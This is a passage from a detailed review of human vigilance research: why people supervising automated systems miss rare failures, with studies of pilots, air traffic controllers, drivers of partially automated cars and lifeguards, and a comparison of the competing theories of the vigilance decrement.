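Testing more people is the only remedy that keeps both the rarity of the failure and the yes-or-no result, but it usually changes who takes part and what they do. Dewis and colleagues could easily recruit 71 people because their study required only a web browser and a simple search for letters. Few power companies could spare 164 trained operators, and members of the public would need a simpler plant. The experimenter may therefore get a more precise result, but from a task that is less like the real one.

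Eye tracking measures how often people check the automated display, so an experiment does not need many failures. A half-hour session with no failures can include hundreds of looks, which lets an experimenter compare designs with far fewer people. But frequent looks do not guarantee detection. People in Thackray and Touchstone's 1988 experiment scanned the screen and still missed matched pairs, so eye tracking is most useful for failures that anyone would recognise at a glance.

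Participants also know that someone is recording them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall, although rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. An eye tracker might have the same effect and make people monitor better in the experiment than they would at work.

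The remaining remedy is to insert test failures into normal work. Airports in many countries do this with threat image projection, in which the screening system adds an image of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who reports the added image learns immediately that it was a test. Supervisors can track each person's detection rate, and in the United States a screener whose monthly rate falls too low must retrain.

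Becker and colleagues tested whether such images also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among similar shapes in 250 pictures, 10 percent of which contained one. In another block, they did the same task with 50 extra pictures added, and learnt after each extra picture whether it had contained a T. For about half the students, the extra pictures all contained a T and were scattered through the block. The rest saw the extra pictures in one batch halfway through, and half of those pictures contained a T.

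Both methods increased detection of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent throughout. Students also took longer to decide that a picture was empty, 2.99 seconds on average compared with 2.76. These results are promising because other attempts to help people find rare targets, such as making them wait before responding, had mostly failed.

In later experiments, when students searched for both a T and an O, the tests mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in the tests. The tests also worked without feedback, and Becker and colleagues concluded that they worked by making targets seem more common. In the first experiment, the scattered tests actually made targets more common, raising the share of pictures that contained a T from 10 percent to 25 percent (75 of 300).

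A plant manager who inserted only stuck valves might therefore train operators to find stuck valves and leave them no better at noticing a faulty pump. Managers can also insert only failures they have thought of, and the most dangerous failure may be one that nobody expected. Tests could also increase false alarms, and in a plant a false alarm might cause an unnecessary shutdown. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms.

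Inserting test failures makes failures too common for an experimenter to study how operators respond to rare ones. If a real failure occurs once in 10,000 hours and a test occurs once in every eight-hour shift, operators encounter 1,250 tests for each real failure. Their detection rate is then a poor estimate of how they would perform without tests. If a workplace keeps the tests permanently, however, operators will continue to encounter failures that often, so the measured rate is a fair guide to how they will handle real failures that resemble the tests.

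## Long sessions, repeated days and why detection declines

A supervisor who waits months for a failure works in shifts and goes home between them. If attention fell a little further each day, an experienced operator would be much less watchful than any laboratory participant. If it recovers overnight, one session may reveal most of the problem. Whether it recovers also helps to identify what causes the vigilance decrement, because only some of the proposed causes should disappear after a night's rest.

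### What fits into a short test

Traditional vigilance tasks last between half an hour and several hours. *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemodynamics* (Helton, Hollander and colleagues, 2007) used a version that takes about 12 minutes. In tests of this kind, faint letters flash on a screen at nearly one a second, and participants respond to one particular letter. Detection falls within minutes because the letters appear so quickly and the target is so hard to see.

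With a short test, an experimenter can test many people, repeat the test after a sleepless night, or record brain activity from start to finish. But the test is too short to include rare signals.

| Length of watch | Signals at one every five minutes | Signals at one an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes (abbreviated test) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 hours (Mackworth's longer tests) | 24 | 2 |
| 3 hours (Adams's air-defence display) | 36 | 3 |
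| 8 hours (a common working shift) | 96 | 8 |

If signals came at random about once an hour, some 82 percent of people would finish a 12-minute test without meeting one.

A short test may also end before detection stops declining. *Predicting Human Performance III*, an analysis of 37 studies with simple visual signals, reports that the decline for stationary signals was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. At that pace, a 12-minute test would end about a third of the way through the decline. Presenting events rapidly can make the decline happen sooner, but it may then have a different cause. Someone who misses letters after ten minutes of straining to read one every second may not be in the same state as someone who misses a stuck valve in the third hour of a quiet night.

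A short test can show whether one group's performance on rapid, difficult judgements declines faster than another's, but it cannot detect sleepiness that takes hours to develop or a habit of checking less that forms over weeks.

In some much longer experiments in the 1960s, people worked at a set of tasks for at least eight hours a day over at least 12 days. Monitoring signals came only nine times an hour, but a person would meet more than 800 of them over 12 days. Few laboratories can run experiments this long, and most of what we know about repeated watches comes from shorter sessions.

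### Ten watches of three hours

Adams used his air-defence display to test whether the decrement builds up from day to day. Twelve people watched six aircraft for three hours on each of nine consecutive days, with one signal per minute on average. After a week off, they did a tenth watch.

Responses slowed during the daily watches, but there was no reliable slowing from one day to the next, and the week off made no difference. Part of the slowing within a day came after participants had noticed a change, because they also took slightly longer to reach for the button.

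Six aircraft are fairly easy to search, so Adams, Humes and Sieveking (1963), in *Monitoring of Complex Visual Display*, repeated the experiment with 36, suspecting that people would gradually lose interest in searching such a crowded screen. (Adams's final report also gives the number of aircraft as 33 in places, but the published paper has 36.) The 12 participants took about three times as long to find a change as those who had watched six aircraft, but they got faster until about the seventh day and then levelled off. On most days they still slowed down as the watch went on.

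Improvement across days could hide a growing loss of attention if people learned the task faster than they tired of it. In that case, the week's rest should have removed the accumulated fatigue and left most of the learning intact, so performance should have jumped on the tenth day. It did not jump in either experiment, though with 12 people in each, Adams could have missed a small effect.

These results are reassuring for work that resembles the experiment. But nine three-hour watches total 27 hours, less than an ordinary working week. Participants also received about 180 signals a day, so they found something in every session.

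That may explain why Bailey and Scerbo later found the opposite trend, with people monitoring highly reliable automation less well as they gained experience. Practice could improve people's skill in both studies, but Adams's participants also learned that a letter changed every minute or so, while Bailey and Scerbo's learned that the automation hardly ever failed and that checking it was usually a waste of time.

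Two older experiments roughly agree with Adams's. Schroeder, Touchstone and colleagues (1994), in *Maintaining Vigilance on a Simulated ATC Monitoring Task Across Repeated Sessions*, describe one from 1960 in which three people listened for signals on five consecutive days. They detected fewer signals as each session went on, but their performance did not change consistently from day to day. In the other, a wartime study by Donald Lindsley and colleagues, radar operators watched for four hours a day over three weeks, and a loss of efficiency became apparent only on the third day. However, Schroeder and colleagues also list this study among those that found improvement with practice, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the loss.

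### Practice can hide a decline

Schroeder and colleagues had 20 students each watch the simulated air traffic display, with 16 aircraft, for two hours on three days about a week apart.

The students looked for matched pairs and losses of data, as in the earlier experiments. If they failed to notice a matched pair within 26 seconds, the two aircraft began to flash and an alarm sounded. They also had to find small green triangles, which represented unidentified aircraft, among scattered green dots of about the same size. Each triangle stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds.

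On all three days, students missed more matched pairs in the last half-hour than in any earlier half-hour. They noticed pairs faster on later days, so practice again improved performance without removing the decline. Their responses to losses of data, the obvious signal, did not get worse during a session.

The triangles gave a more interesting result.

| Day | Average time to find a triangle, first hour | Second hour |
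|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3 s | 18.9 s |
| 2 | 13.5 s | 15.4 s |
| 3 | 11.4 s | 17.1 s |

On the first day, students were still learning and improved during the session. On the third day, they started more than twice as fast as on the first, then slowed by nearly six seconds. Only the difference between days was statistically significant, so the reversal may be due to chance. If it is real, an experimenter who stopped after one day would have wrongly concluded that the task produced no decrement, because learning was masking it.

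Times improved most for triangles near the centre of the screen, where the average fell from 19 seconds to under 9. Near the edges, it fell only from about 25 seconds to 20. This may mean that people can practise for hours without learning to search the whole display.

The researchers attributed the missed pairs to brief lapses of attention, not to a general slowing. Their main evidence was that, for pairs noticed before the alarm, the average time stayed close to 13 seconds in both the first and second hours. But the alarm came after 26 seconds, and anyone whose looks are further apart than that will average half of it, 13 seconds, on the pairs they notice in time, however rarely they look. The steady average is therefore consistent with either lapses or slower scanning.

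Students also rated how they felt before and after each session. They rated themselves less attentive on arrival each day (6.9, then 6.0, then 5.2), and always reported more boredom at the end of a session than at the start. Yet their performance improved, so self-reported boredom is evidently a poor guide to how well people are monitoring.

Whatever causes the decrement thus seems to act within hours and wear off by the next session, at least when signals are frequent. Several explanations fit this pattern, and they make different predictions about complex work.

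### Too little stimulation

The arousal account, popular in Adams's time, rests on physiology. When something stimulates a sense, one signal travels to the part of the brain that handles that sense. A second signal goes through the reticular formation, a network in the brain stem, and makes the rest of the brain more alert. Experiments on cats had shown that this alerting effect weakens when the same stimulus is repeated and returns when the stimulus changes. Someone watching an unchanging display would therefore become less alert as the watch went on, even while looking straight at it.

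On this account, a complex task should be easier to sustain than a simple one because it is more stimulating and varied. But stimulation helps only up to a point. Hemmerich and colleagues describe arousal as a general readiness to react, and note that people perform badly when it is too high as well as too low. For example, an operator with 40 alarms sounding may be wide awake and still take in very little.

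In *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) tested whether the decline reflected boredom or mental fatigue. Their results are some of the best support for boredom. Participants searched a display for targets for more than an hour while the researchers recorded their heartbeat and breathing. Responses slowed after about half an hour. If participants had been struggling to keep up, they should have shown physical signs of effort, but their hearts slowed down, and they described an experience closer to boredom than to hard mental work.

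The results in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (2021) are harder to explain by low arousal. The pupil's resting size between events varies with general arousal, while its brief widening after an event reflects how strongly the person responds to that event. In visual vigilance tasks, the brief widening tracked the decline in performance, but the resting size did not. People appeared to respond less strongly to each event without becoming less aroused overall.

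Adams's own tests mostly went against the account, apart from the benefit of making decisions. He kept it anyway because nobody had specified which kinds of stimulation ought to matter. That is a fair reason not to reject the account, but without that specification, almost any result could be made to fit it.

### Too much work or too little

The next two accounts are nearly opposites. According to resource theory, watching is hard work because each judgement draws on a limited supply of mental resources, and continuous watching uses these up faster than people can replace them. According to the mindlessness account, which Ian Robertson and colleagues put forward in 1997, watching is so undemanding that people stop paying attention and respond out of habit. Buckley (2016) calls these theories of overload and underload. In the underload theory, people struggle to keep themselves alert when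 the task does nothing to help them.

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, set out to decide between these accounts. Some participants did a traditional vigilance task, pressing a button for the rare signals. Others did a version modeled on Robertson's, pressing the button for every ordinary event and holding back when a signal appeared. Constant pressing should encourage people to respond out of habit, so if the mindlessness account is right, this version should feel undemanding.

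Detection declined in both tasks, and on standard questionnaires afterwards both groups reported equally high workload and stress. They also reported worrying about their performance, which people responding without thinking presumably would not do. Grier and colleagues concluded that vigilance takes effort.

Participants' reports of heavy workload are strong evidence that they did not find the tasks easy, but weaker evidence that they used up a limited mental resource. Fighting boredom is tiring, so someone who repeatedly has to bring their attention back to a dull task might well report a heavy workload.

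Resource theorists also have physiological evidence. Helton and colleagues cite studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed as detections declined, and in which overall flow was higher when the task demanded more. Without a measure that is independent of performance, the theory risks being circular, because a fall in detections would be the only evidence that resources have run low. But slower blood flow could also mean that people have stopped trying. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes resource theory as the most popular account, but as qualitative and vague at best.

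The theory predicts that the extra displays, comparisons and duties in complex work will make the decline steeper. This fits Parasuraman's results with judgements that load memory, and the missed pairs on crowded air traffic displays. People who monitor partially automated cars in a driving simulator also do worse as the drive gets longer and as the monitoring gets more demanding.

Adams's decision experiments are the hardest results for resource theory to explain, because the extra work of deciding should have used up resources and made the decline steeper, but it did not. His memory task is also hard to explain, because it was demanding but did not make performance decline any faster.

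### Wandering minds in front of an autopilot

Mind wandering is closely related to mindlessness but easier to measure, because experimenters can interrupt people and ask what they were thinking about. Most such studies use simple tasks, but Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, used a task closer to supervising an automated system.

Sixteen people monitored an autopilot flying an unmanned aircraft. About every 45 seconds, an obstacle appeared in the aircraft's path, and the autopilot turned left or right to avoid it. Participants clicked a button to acknowledge each turn and each return to course. If the autopilot had turned towards another obstacle, they had to click a different button to make the aircraft descend. About every two minutes, a question about where their attention had been appeared on a second screen.

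Each person did this on two days, for about 50 minutes a day. On one day the autopilot made 27 mistakes in 67 turns, and on the other it made five. The researchers expected people to trust the safer autopilot more and to let their minds wander more when using it.

Participants did trust it more and found it less demanding to monitor. But they thought about unrelated things equally often with both autopilots. Such thoughts rose from 30 percent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten. Another third of the reports in the last ten minutes were about matters related to the task, such as how well the person was doing. That leaves at most 20 percent in which the participant was concentrating on the task itself.

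Participants clicked to acknowledge something about every 22 seconds, but regular responses alone do not seem to hold attention. This is compatible with Adams's results, since acknowledging a turn requires no decision unless the autopilot has made a mistake.

Participants rated the task as less demanding and had smaller pupils when their minds had wandered, which suggests that they were less engaged. But mind wandering may not have caused the missed failures, because people also grow tired over 50 minutes, and a tired person might both daydream more and react less. Individuals also differed greatly.

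Gouraud and colleagues found that people's minds wandered equally whether 7 or 40 percent of the autopilot's turns were wrong. But even the safer autopilot made a mistake every ten minutes on average. The finding does not establish whether the same is true of an autopilot that makes one mistake a year, when people would have far better reason to think about something else.

If mind wandering causes the decrement, giving people more to do should help, because it leaves less room for unrelated thoughts. But people with more to do often monitor worse. Of Molloy and Parasuraman's two groups that monitored gauges, only the one that also had tracking and fuel tasks did worse late in the session. The tracking task may have left no room for unrelated thoughts and still drawn participants' attention away from the gauges. When people have several duties, attending to the other work has much the same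 effect on monitoring as mind wandering.

### Whether watching still seems worthwhile

A fourth group of theories explains the decline as a gradual change of priorities. At first, the instruction to watch a display outweighs the other things people could be doing or thinking about. As time passes and nothing happens, the goal weakens and attention moves elsewhere. These theories don't assume that any mental resource has run out. Gartenberg (2018) similarly attributes the difficulty to keeping attention on something mundane, since the tasks themselves are usually simple. Hemmerich and colleagues add that a watcher who gets little reward is likely to disengage or look for something else to do, unless the task still seems useful.

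If detection declines because the goal has weakened, a brief reminder should restore it. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras tested this in 2011. Participants spent most of an hour looking at lines on a screen and reporting the shorter ones. One group stopped twice for a very short memory task, and their detection did not decline, while the other groups got worse. A few seconds of different work were very unlikely to have replenished a mental reserve, so the result strongly supported the goal account.

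The idea that people need only drop the goal and pick it up again has not held up well. William Helton and Paul Russell tried a similar break the following year and still found a decline. In a later comparison, people performed best after a complete rest and worst after continuing the same task, while those who switched to other mental work generally fell in between. If the idea were right, other work should have helped as much as rest. The pattern suggests that the original task wears out something specific, which recovers partly during other work and more fully during rest.

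Even short rests can greatly reduce the decline in performance. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Herbert Jenkins in which people watched a version of Mackworth's clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they noticed fewer double jumps and responded to the light more slowly as time went on. When they rested for 30 seconds every five minutes, which took up about a tenth of the watch, both effects were much smaller.

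Jenkins also found that, on average, people detected the most double jumps and made the fewest false reports when they responded to the light fastest. This looks like the effect of alertness that comes and goes and affects both tasks at once. A change in the response criterion would not produce this pattern.

For complex work, the goal account predicts that people will neglect automation when something more rewarding competes with it, however difficult either task is. It also suggests improving monitoring by making it more rewarding, which resource theory would not suggest. The single encouraging message in Mackworth's experiment may have worked this way, but the account needs to explain why his standing warning to expect more signals, which also appealed to priorities, failed.

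### Learning how rare signals are

The last account attributes the decline to expectation. People begin a watch without knowing how often signals will come, and because practice sessions often contain many, they expect many at first. When they find fewer, they start to require stronger evidence before reporting one. They then miss more signals, which makes signals seem even rarer, so they require stronger evidence still.

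Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun provided good evidence for this in 1969. Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. This signal appeared in 2 to 36 percent of the rows, depending on the participant. *The vigilance decrement* reports that people shown more signals had more hits and more false alarms. Over time both tended to fall and the criterion became stricter, especially when signals were rare, but sensitivity did not change.

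Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, drew the same conclusion from a different laboratory task. If they are right, much of the decrement in such tasks is a change in how people respond to doubtful signals, and designers could reduce it by making signals clearer or by telling people more about how often to expect them.

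But Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had already found a result in 1963 that expectation cannot easily explain. Their participants watched a steadily moving clock hand that occasionally paused for a moment. Sensitivity fell during the watch even when participants knew how the signals were distributed. It also fell when they had to choose between alternatives, so that their willingness to report a signal played no part.

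The daily slowing in Adams's ten-day experiments is also hard to explain by adjusted expectations alone. By the end of the first day or two, participants had seen hundreds of signals at the same rate and had little left to learn about it, so the slowing should have stopped. Instead, it continued for most of the ten sessions. Something that recovers overnight must also contribute, because people would not forget the signal rate between sessions.

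Still, expectation could matter far more when failures are rare. A plant operator's belief that nothing will go wrong today develops over months, and a weekend off will not change it. The experiments with frequent signals may have revealed only temporary causes of the decline in detection and missed this lasting one.

### Complex tasks without a decrement

Neville Moray and S. Haudegond reported in 1998 no decrement in a complex dynamic task, one that keeps changing while people watch it. The early studies that had made Adams unsure what to expect had found none either. But Adams, Howell and Thackray all found some decline on complex displays. In a 1986 review cited in *Maintaining Vigilance*, Parasuraman concluded that more recent experiments supported a decrement in complex as well as simple tasks.

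A flat result may mean that a complex task keeps people attentive. Hemmerich and colleagues would say that some such tasks do not involve vigilance. They reserve that word for watching when little happens, such as driving along an empty motorway, and use "sustained attention" when there is always something to deal with, such as driving through a city at rush hour. Monitoring a process plant is closer to sustained attention during a busy changeover and closer to vigilance at three in the morning.

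But performance can also stay level because nearly everyone catches every signal, or because people are still learning and improve as fast as they tire, as may have happened with the triangles on the first day. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure attention as well as detection, preferably after participants have practised for several days. One report of no decrement in a dynamic task shows that the decline is not inevitable, but it does not identify which feature of the task prevented it.

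### Where the accounts disagree

Taken in their simplest forms, the accounts make these predictions:

| Proposed cause | If the watcher also has to make decisions | After a short spell of different mental work | On later days, at the same signal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low arousal | Smaller decline | Recovery | Decline returns each day |
| Depleted resources | Larger decline | Little recovery if the work draws on the same resources | Decline returns each day |
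| Mind wandering | Smaller decline, if the decisions concern the display | Recovery | Decline returns each day |
| Weakening of the goal | Smaller decline if the decisions make watching seem worthwhile | Recovery | Decline returns each day |
| Changed expectation | No change | Little recovery | Little further decline |

The evidence on the first prediction favours the arousal theory for Adams's display and the resource theory for Parasuraman's flight simulation. These results need not conflict, because Adams's participants made decisions about the aircraft they were watching, whereas Parasuraman's had to look away from the gauges to do their other work. A theory based only on how much work people do, and not on where they have to look to do it, will get one of these cases wrong.

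The evidence for the second prediction comes from simple tasks, and the evidence for the third comes mainly from Adams and Schroeder. None of the experiments described so far tested several of these accounts against each other in the same complex task, with the same signals and the same people. Adams came closest, but he tested only the arousal account and did not take physiological measures or collect reports of mind wandering.

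In 1962 Judith Frankmann and Adams complained that the theories of why detection declines were too loosely stated to test. *The vigilance decrement* quotes them with approval and suggests that researchers may have held the subject back by trying to prove their own theories. Hemmerich and colleagues find no unified theory that explains why the decrement takes different forms in different settings. Several causes may operate together, in proportions that depend on the task.

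A direct test would not be very difficult. People could monitor the 16-aircraft display for two hours on several days, until they had stopped improving. On some days they would make a decision about each aircraft they inspected, on others they would do an equally hard task on a separate screen, and on others they would only watch. Resource theory predicts that either kind of extra work would make the decline in detection steeper, while the arousal account predicts that either would make it smaller. If the decisions about aircraft reduced the decline and the separate task increased it, neither theory would be adequate, and designers would mainly need to know whether a supervisor's other duties keep attention on the automation or take it away.

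## Monitoring by professionals in simulators and at work

Most of the experiments so far used students or volunteers who were new to the system they were watching. Airline pilots know their systems thoroughly and normally have other duties as well. On a modern airliner, one pilot flies while the other, called the pilot monitoring, watches for anything that goes wrong. The pilot monitoring must also call out certain altitudes during climbs and descents so that both pilots know what the aircraft is doing.

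### Missed altitude callouts

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, counted how often pilots made these callouts. The participants were 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours. In a full-motion simulator at NASA, each served as pilot monitoring on two arrivals and one approach, each about 16 minutes long. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter sitting behind them asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else, and noted whether they were busy with another task.

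Each pilot had nine callouts to make. The experimenters lost the records of two callouts, which left 142 across all the pilots. Pilots missed 35 of these, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all nine.

The callouts came about once every five and a half minutes. Adams's participants missed hardly any signals that came at a similar rate, but they only had to notice a changed letter. The pilots had to remember to speak when the altitude reached a particular value, and people easily forget an intention when something interrupts them. The experiment therefore measures how well pilots perform a real monitoring duty, but it does not show how often they would miss an automation failure.

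Casner and Schooler sorted the misses by what the pilot had been doing:

| Circumstances of the miss | Missed callouts |
|---|---|
| Busy with another task | 9 |
| Thinking about something unrelated to the flight | 8 |
| Both | 6 |
| Neither | 12 |

They attributed no misses to a decline during steady watching, because pilots did about as well on the third callout of a flight segment as on the first. But there were fewer than 50 callouts at each position, so a fall from 80 to 65 percent would probably not have been statistically significant. A 16-minute watch is also short, although in many laboratory tests most of the decline happens within that time.

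The evidence for distraction is fairly strong. Pilots made 82 percent of callouts when they had nothing else to do and 42 percent when they were talking or operating equipment. They missed 15 of the 26 callouts that came due during other work, but would have missed only about 5 if they had done as well as when they were free.

The evidence that daydreaming caused misses is weaker. Casner and Schooler linked a miss to daydreaming if the pilot reported unrelated thoughts at the next question, up to two minutes later. Answers given just before a callout did not predict whether the pilot would make it. When pilots had no other task, 30 percent of all callouts preceded a report of unrelated thoughts, so about 6 of the 20 misses in this group would have preceded one by chance. The actual number was 8.

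The phase of flight also mattered.

| Thoughts reported after the callout | Callouts made on arrival | Callouts made on approach |
|---|---|---|
| About the flight | 53 of 58 (91%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| About something else | 15 of 22 (68%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots saved their daydreaming for gaps in the work, where it did no harm. Pilots may have had some control over when their minds wandered, but the evidence for this is slim. An approach has gaps while the crew waits for the controller's next instruction, whereas the callouts during an arrival follow directly on one another. On approach, 32 of the 38 reports of unrelated thoughts (84 percent) came in a gap. But 81 of the 110 questions (74 percent, misprinted in the paper as 84) were also asked in gaps, so most of the daydreams would have fallen there anyway.

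### Why people at work rarely sit and stare

People in laboratory vigilance tasks usually have nothing to do but watch. Pilots also answer radio calls, read checklists and talk to each other. They were busy with such tasks at 22 percent of the experimenter's checks, and the tasks were spread evenly over the flight, so they seldom watched for more than a few minutes without interruption. Casner and Schooler cite similar findings for lifeguards and prison guards, who must stop scanning to deal with the rule-breaking they are looking for.

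Interruptions and daydreams partly replaced each other. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 10 percent of the time when busy and 43 percent of the time when free.

The pilots' minds also wandered from the start of a flight segment, whereas in Gouraud's autopilot experiment unrelated thoughts became more common over 50 minutes. Casner and Schooler's explanation is that novices need time to learn how seldom a task needs their attention, but experienced pilots already know. An expert might then show no vigilance decrement because attention was low from the start. An experimenter looking only for a decline would find nothing wrong with pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts throughout.

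Responsibility also seemed to matter. At the highest level of automation, both pilots mostly watched the aircraft fly, but participants reported unrelated thoughts 41 percent of the time as pilot monitoring and 21 percent as pilot flying. Both jobs involved similar amounts of other activity, so the difference may come from how far a pilot feels in charge of the flight. The rate for the pilot monitoring did not differ significantly when the other pilot flew by hand instead of using the automation, even though hand-flying leaves more room for error.

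### Air traffic controllers

Vigilance researchers have often studied air traffic controllers, but they have rarely measured how many conflicts controllers miss as a watch goes on. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, studied professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service. (The number of controllers is 10 in the abstract and 14 in the methods section; the statistical tests are consistent with 10.) In a simulation based on real traffic at Munich, the controllers watched a highly automated system for 45 minutes and stepped in only if aircraft came too close together. In a second scenario, the system switched between more and less automation according to each controller's brain activity.

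A vigilance index, calculated from electrical activity at the scalp, fell significantly from the beginning to the end of both scenarios. To build the index, the researchers recorded each controller during a separate 15-minute session. They asked the controllers questions during the first five minutes to keep them alert, and labelled that period "high vigilance" and the last five minutes "low vigilance". A statistical program then found the brain signals that best separated the two periods.

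An index built this way measures how closely a controller's brain activity resembles their activity at the end of a quiet session. That could reflect falling vigilance, but also boredom, drowsiness or having no questions to answer. In a separate part of the study, the researchers compared the index with the performance of 13 students on a ten-minute reaction test. The correlation with reaction time was −0.24, so the index accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in reaction time. The "significant performance decrement" in the abstract refers to these students' slower reactions, not to anything the controllers missed.

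*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviews 34 studies of how to measure and predict controllers' vigilance. Twenty-two recruited professionals, but most took place in simulators, typically with 10 to 30 people. The review counts four studies as using real shifts or realistic conditions, including Sebastiani's simulation.

In two of the remaining three studies, controllers took a short version of the reaction test that the students took and reported how sleepy they felt. In the full test, a spot appears on a screen at unpredictable intervals of up to ten seconds, and the person presses a key as soon as it appears. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. The third study compared records of controllers' alertness with traffic volume and actual safety incidents, which comes closer to measuring performance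 on the job.

These studies give good reason to worry about controllers late in a shift, because a slow reaction to a spot suggests that a controller is tired. But they don't show how many conflicts that controller would miss. Two aircraft on converging paths may be visible for minutes, so a delay of half a second could be harmless. Someone alert enough to react to a spot might also still fail to compare two altitudes, as the students who watched simulated radar did.

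Predicting people's states from brain and eye recordings is not yet a substitute. The models in the review classified those states with 64 to 100 percent accuracy, but most researchers tested their models on the same people whose data they had used to build them. The lowest figure, 64 percent, came from testing a model on new people doing a different task, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. Aich and colleagues found no model validated during live operations.

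### Forty minutes in a partially automated car

Drivers of partially automated cars supervise automation as part of an everyday activity, though they are not professionals as pilots are. Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested 60 licensed drivers, mostly students, in a simulator. The car steered itself and kept to 60 miles an hour on a straight, foggy road for 40 minutes. Another car waited at each crossroads. Most of these cars had stopped safely, but about 5 percent stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these cars, so the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel on seeing one.

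Half the drivers passed a waiting car every two seconds and half every four. Within each half, the cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for the others. This gave four groups of 15.

Drivers detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and most of the decline came between the first and second ten minutes. They did better when cars came less often and on a predictable side. Detections fell by 6 percent in the easiest condition and 20 percent in the hardest. Rice University's press release about the experiment, *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), puts the decline at 7 to 21 percent. It also reports that even the best group detected only about 88 percent of hazards in the first ten minutes.

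False alarms fell too, and drivers became more reluctant to respond. They may have been adjusting to fewer hazards than in the practice drive, where 10 percent of the cars were dangerous, but their sensitivity also declined slightly. The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that drivers were overloaded, because detections did not fall significantly faster in the harder conditions.

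The hazards were also unlike most hazards on a road. Each waiting car came out of the fog 175 feet ahead and vanished from the display at 146 feet, after about a third of a second. At 60 miles an hour, a real driver would have had the car in view for another 1.7 seconds before reaching it. With a new car every two or four seconds, the experiment resembled Mackworth's clock much more than a quiet motorway. It shows that a realistic setting does not prevent the vigilance decrement when signals are brief and events are frequent. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, also 40 minutes long, in which drivers became slower and less accurate.

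Driving studies often measure vigilance with an extra task instead of road hazards. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes a study by Moritz Körber and colleagues in which people monitored an automated car in a simulator and listened for unusual sounds. Their minds wandered more by the end, their pupils shrank, and their reactions to the sounds tended to slow. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used a detection task on real roads in four makes of partially automated car (*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*). They acknowledge that the task had not yet been shown to measure vigilance accurately in such cars.

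### Waiting for something to check

Drivers in Greenlee's simulator had something to inspect every few seconds. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to wait for something to respond to. Twelve volunteers, none of them described as pilots, supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes with a short break halfway. The display showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all drifted slightly throughout. Occasionally, one of them changed by a larger amount for three seconds. Participants had to press one key if this change went in the same direction as the previous large change and another if it did not.

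The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. People responded more slowly after longer waits, and the difference between the shortest and longest waits was roughly a quarter of a second. They did not slow down as the session went on, and there was no clear evidence that their judgements became less accurate.

That last result excludes the roughly 10 percent of changes to which participants did not respond. The reported 90 percent accuracy therefore covers only the judgements they made. If participants missed more changes late in the session, the analysis would not show it.

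After a long wait, people moved their eyes less and looked longer at one place. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer but did not make fewer eye movements. Waiting and tiredness thus seem to affect watching differently, even though both can slow a supervisor's responses. A supervisor might return from a break well rested and still scan less a minute and a half later because nothing has happened.

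It would be hard to use these signs to warn an individual operator. The researchers used a person's eye movements just before a change to predict whether the response would be fast or slow, and were right at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The longest wait in the experiment was 92 seconds, so the results cannot show whether people slow down much further when they wait for hours.

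### Swimming pools and control rooms

*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) collects similar results from other occupations. Lifeguards' performance began to fall within five minutes of continuous watching. Experience, working memory and the number of swimmers all affected the size of the decline, but none eliminated it. Operators at nuclear facilities disengaged from monitoring over time and missed errors in which a system was in the wrong mode.

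Sharpe and colleagues also cite a review of several occupations, including nuclear work, health care and the military, in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. The effects were often very large, with values above 0.70 on a statistical measure called partial eta squared. Sharpe and colleagues take this to mean that time on task explained most of the variation in performance. But the measure leaves out variation from other sources, such as stable differences between people. If every lifeguard's detection rate fell by just two percentage points, from about 90 percent to about 88, the value could be close to 1. A high value shows that a decline was consistent, but a pool manager would still need to know how many swimmers in trouble the lifeguards missed.

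Some of their other evidence concerns problems other than the effect of watching for a long time. Radiologists are slower and less accurate after working overnight, and sailors who sleep badly have more lapses of attention, but lack of sleep alone could cause both. Their evidence also includes a finding that accidents are twice as severe in jobs that demand high vigilance, but such jobs may be more dangerous, so that the same lapse does more harm.

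### Accidents and incident reports

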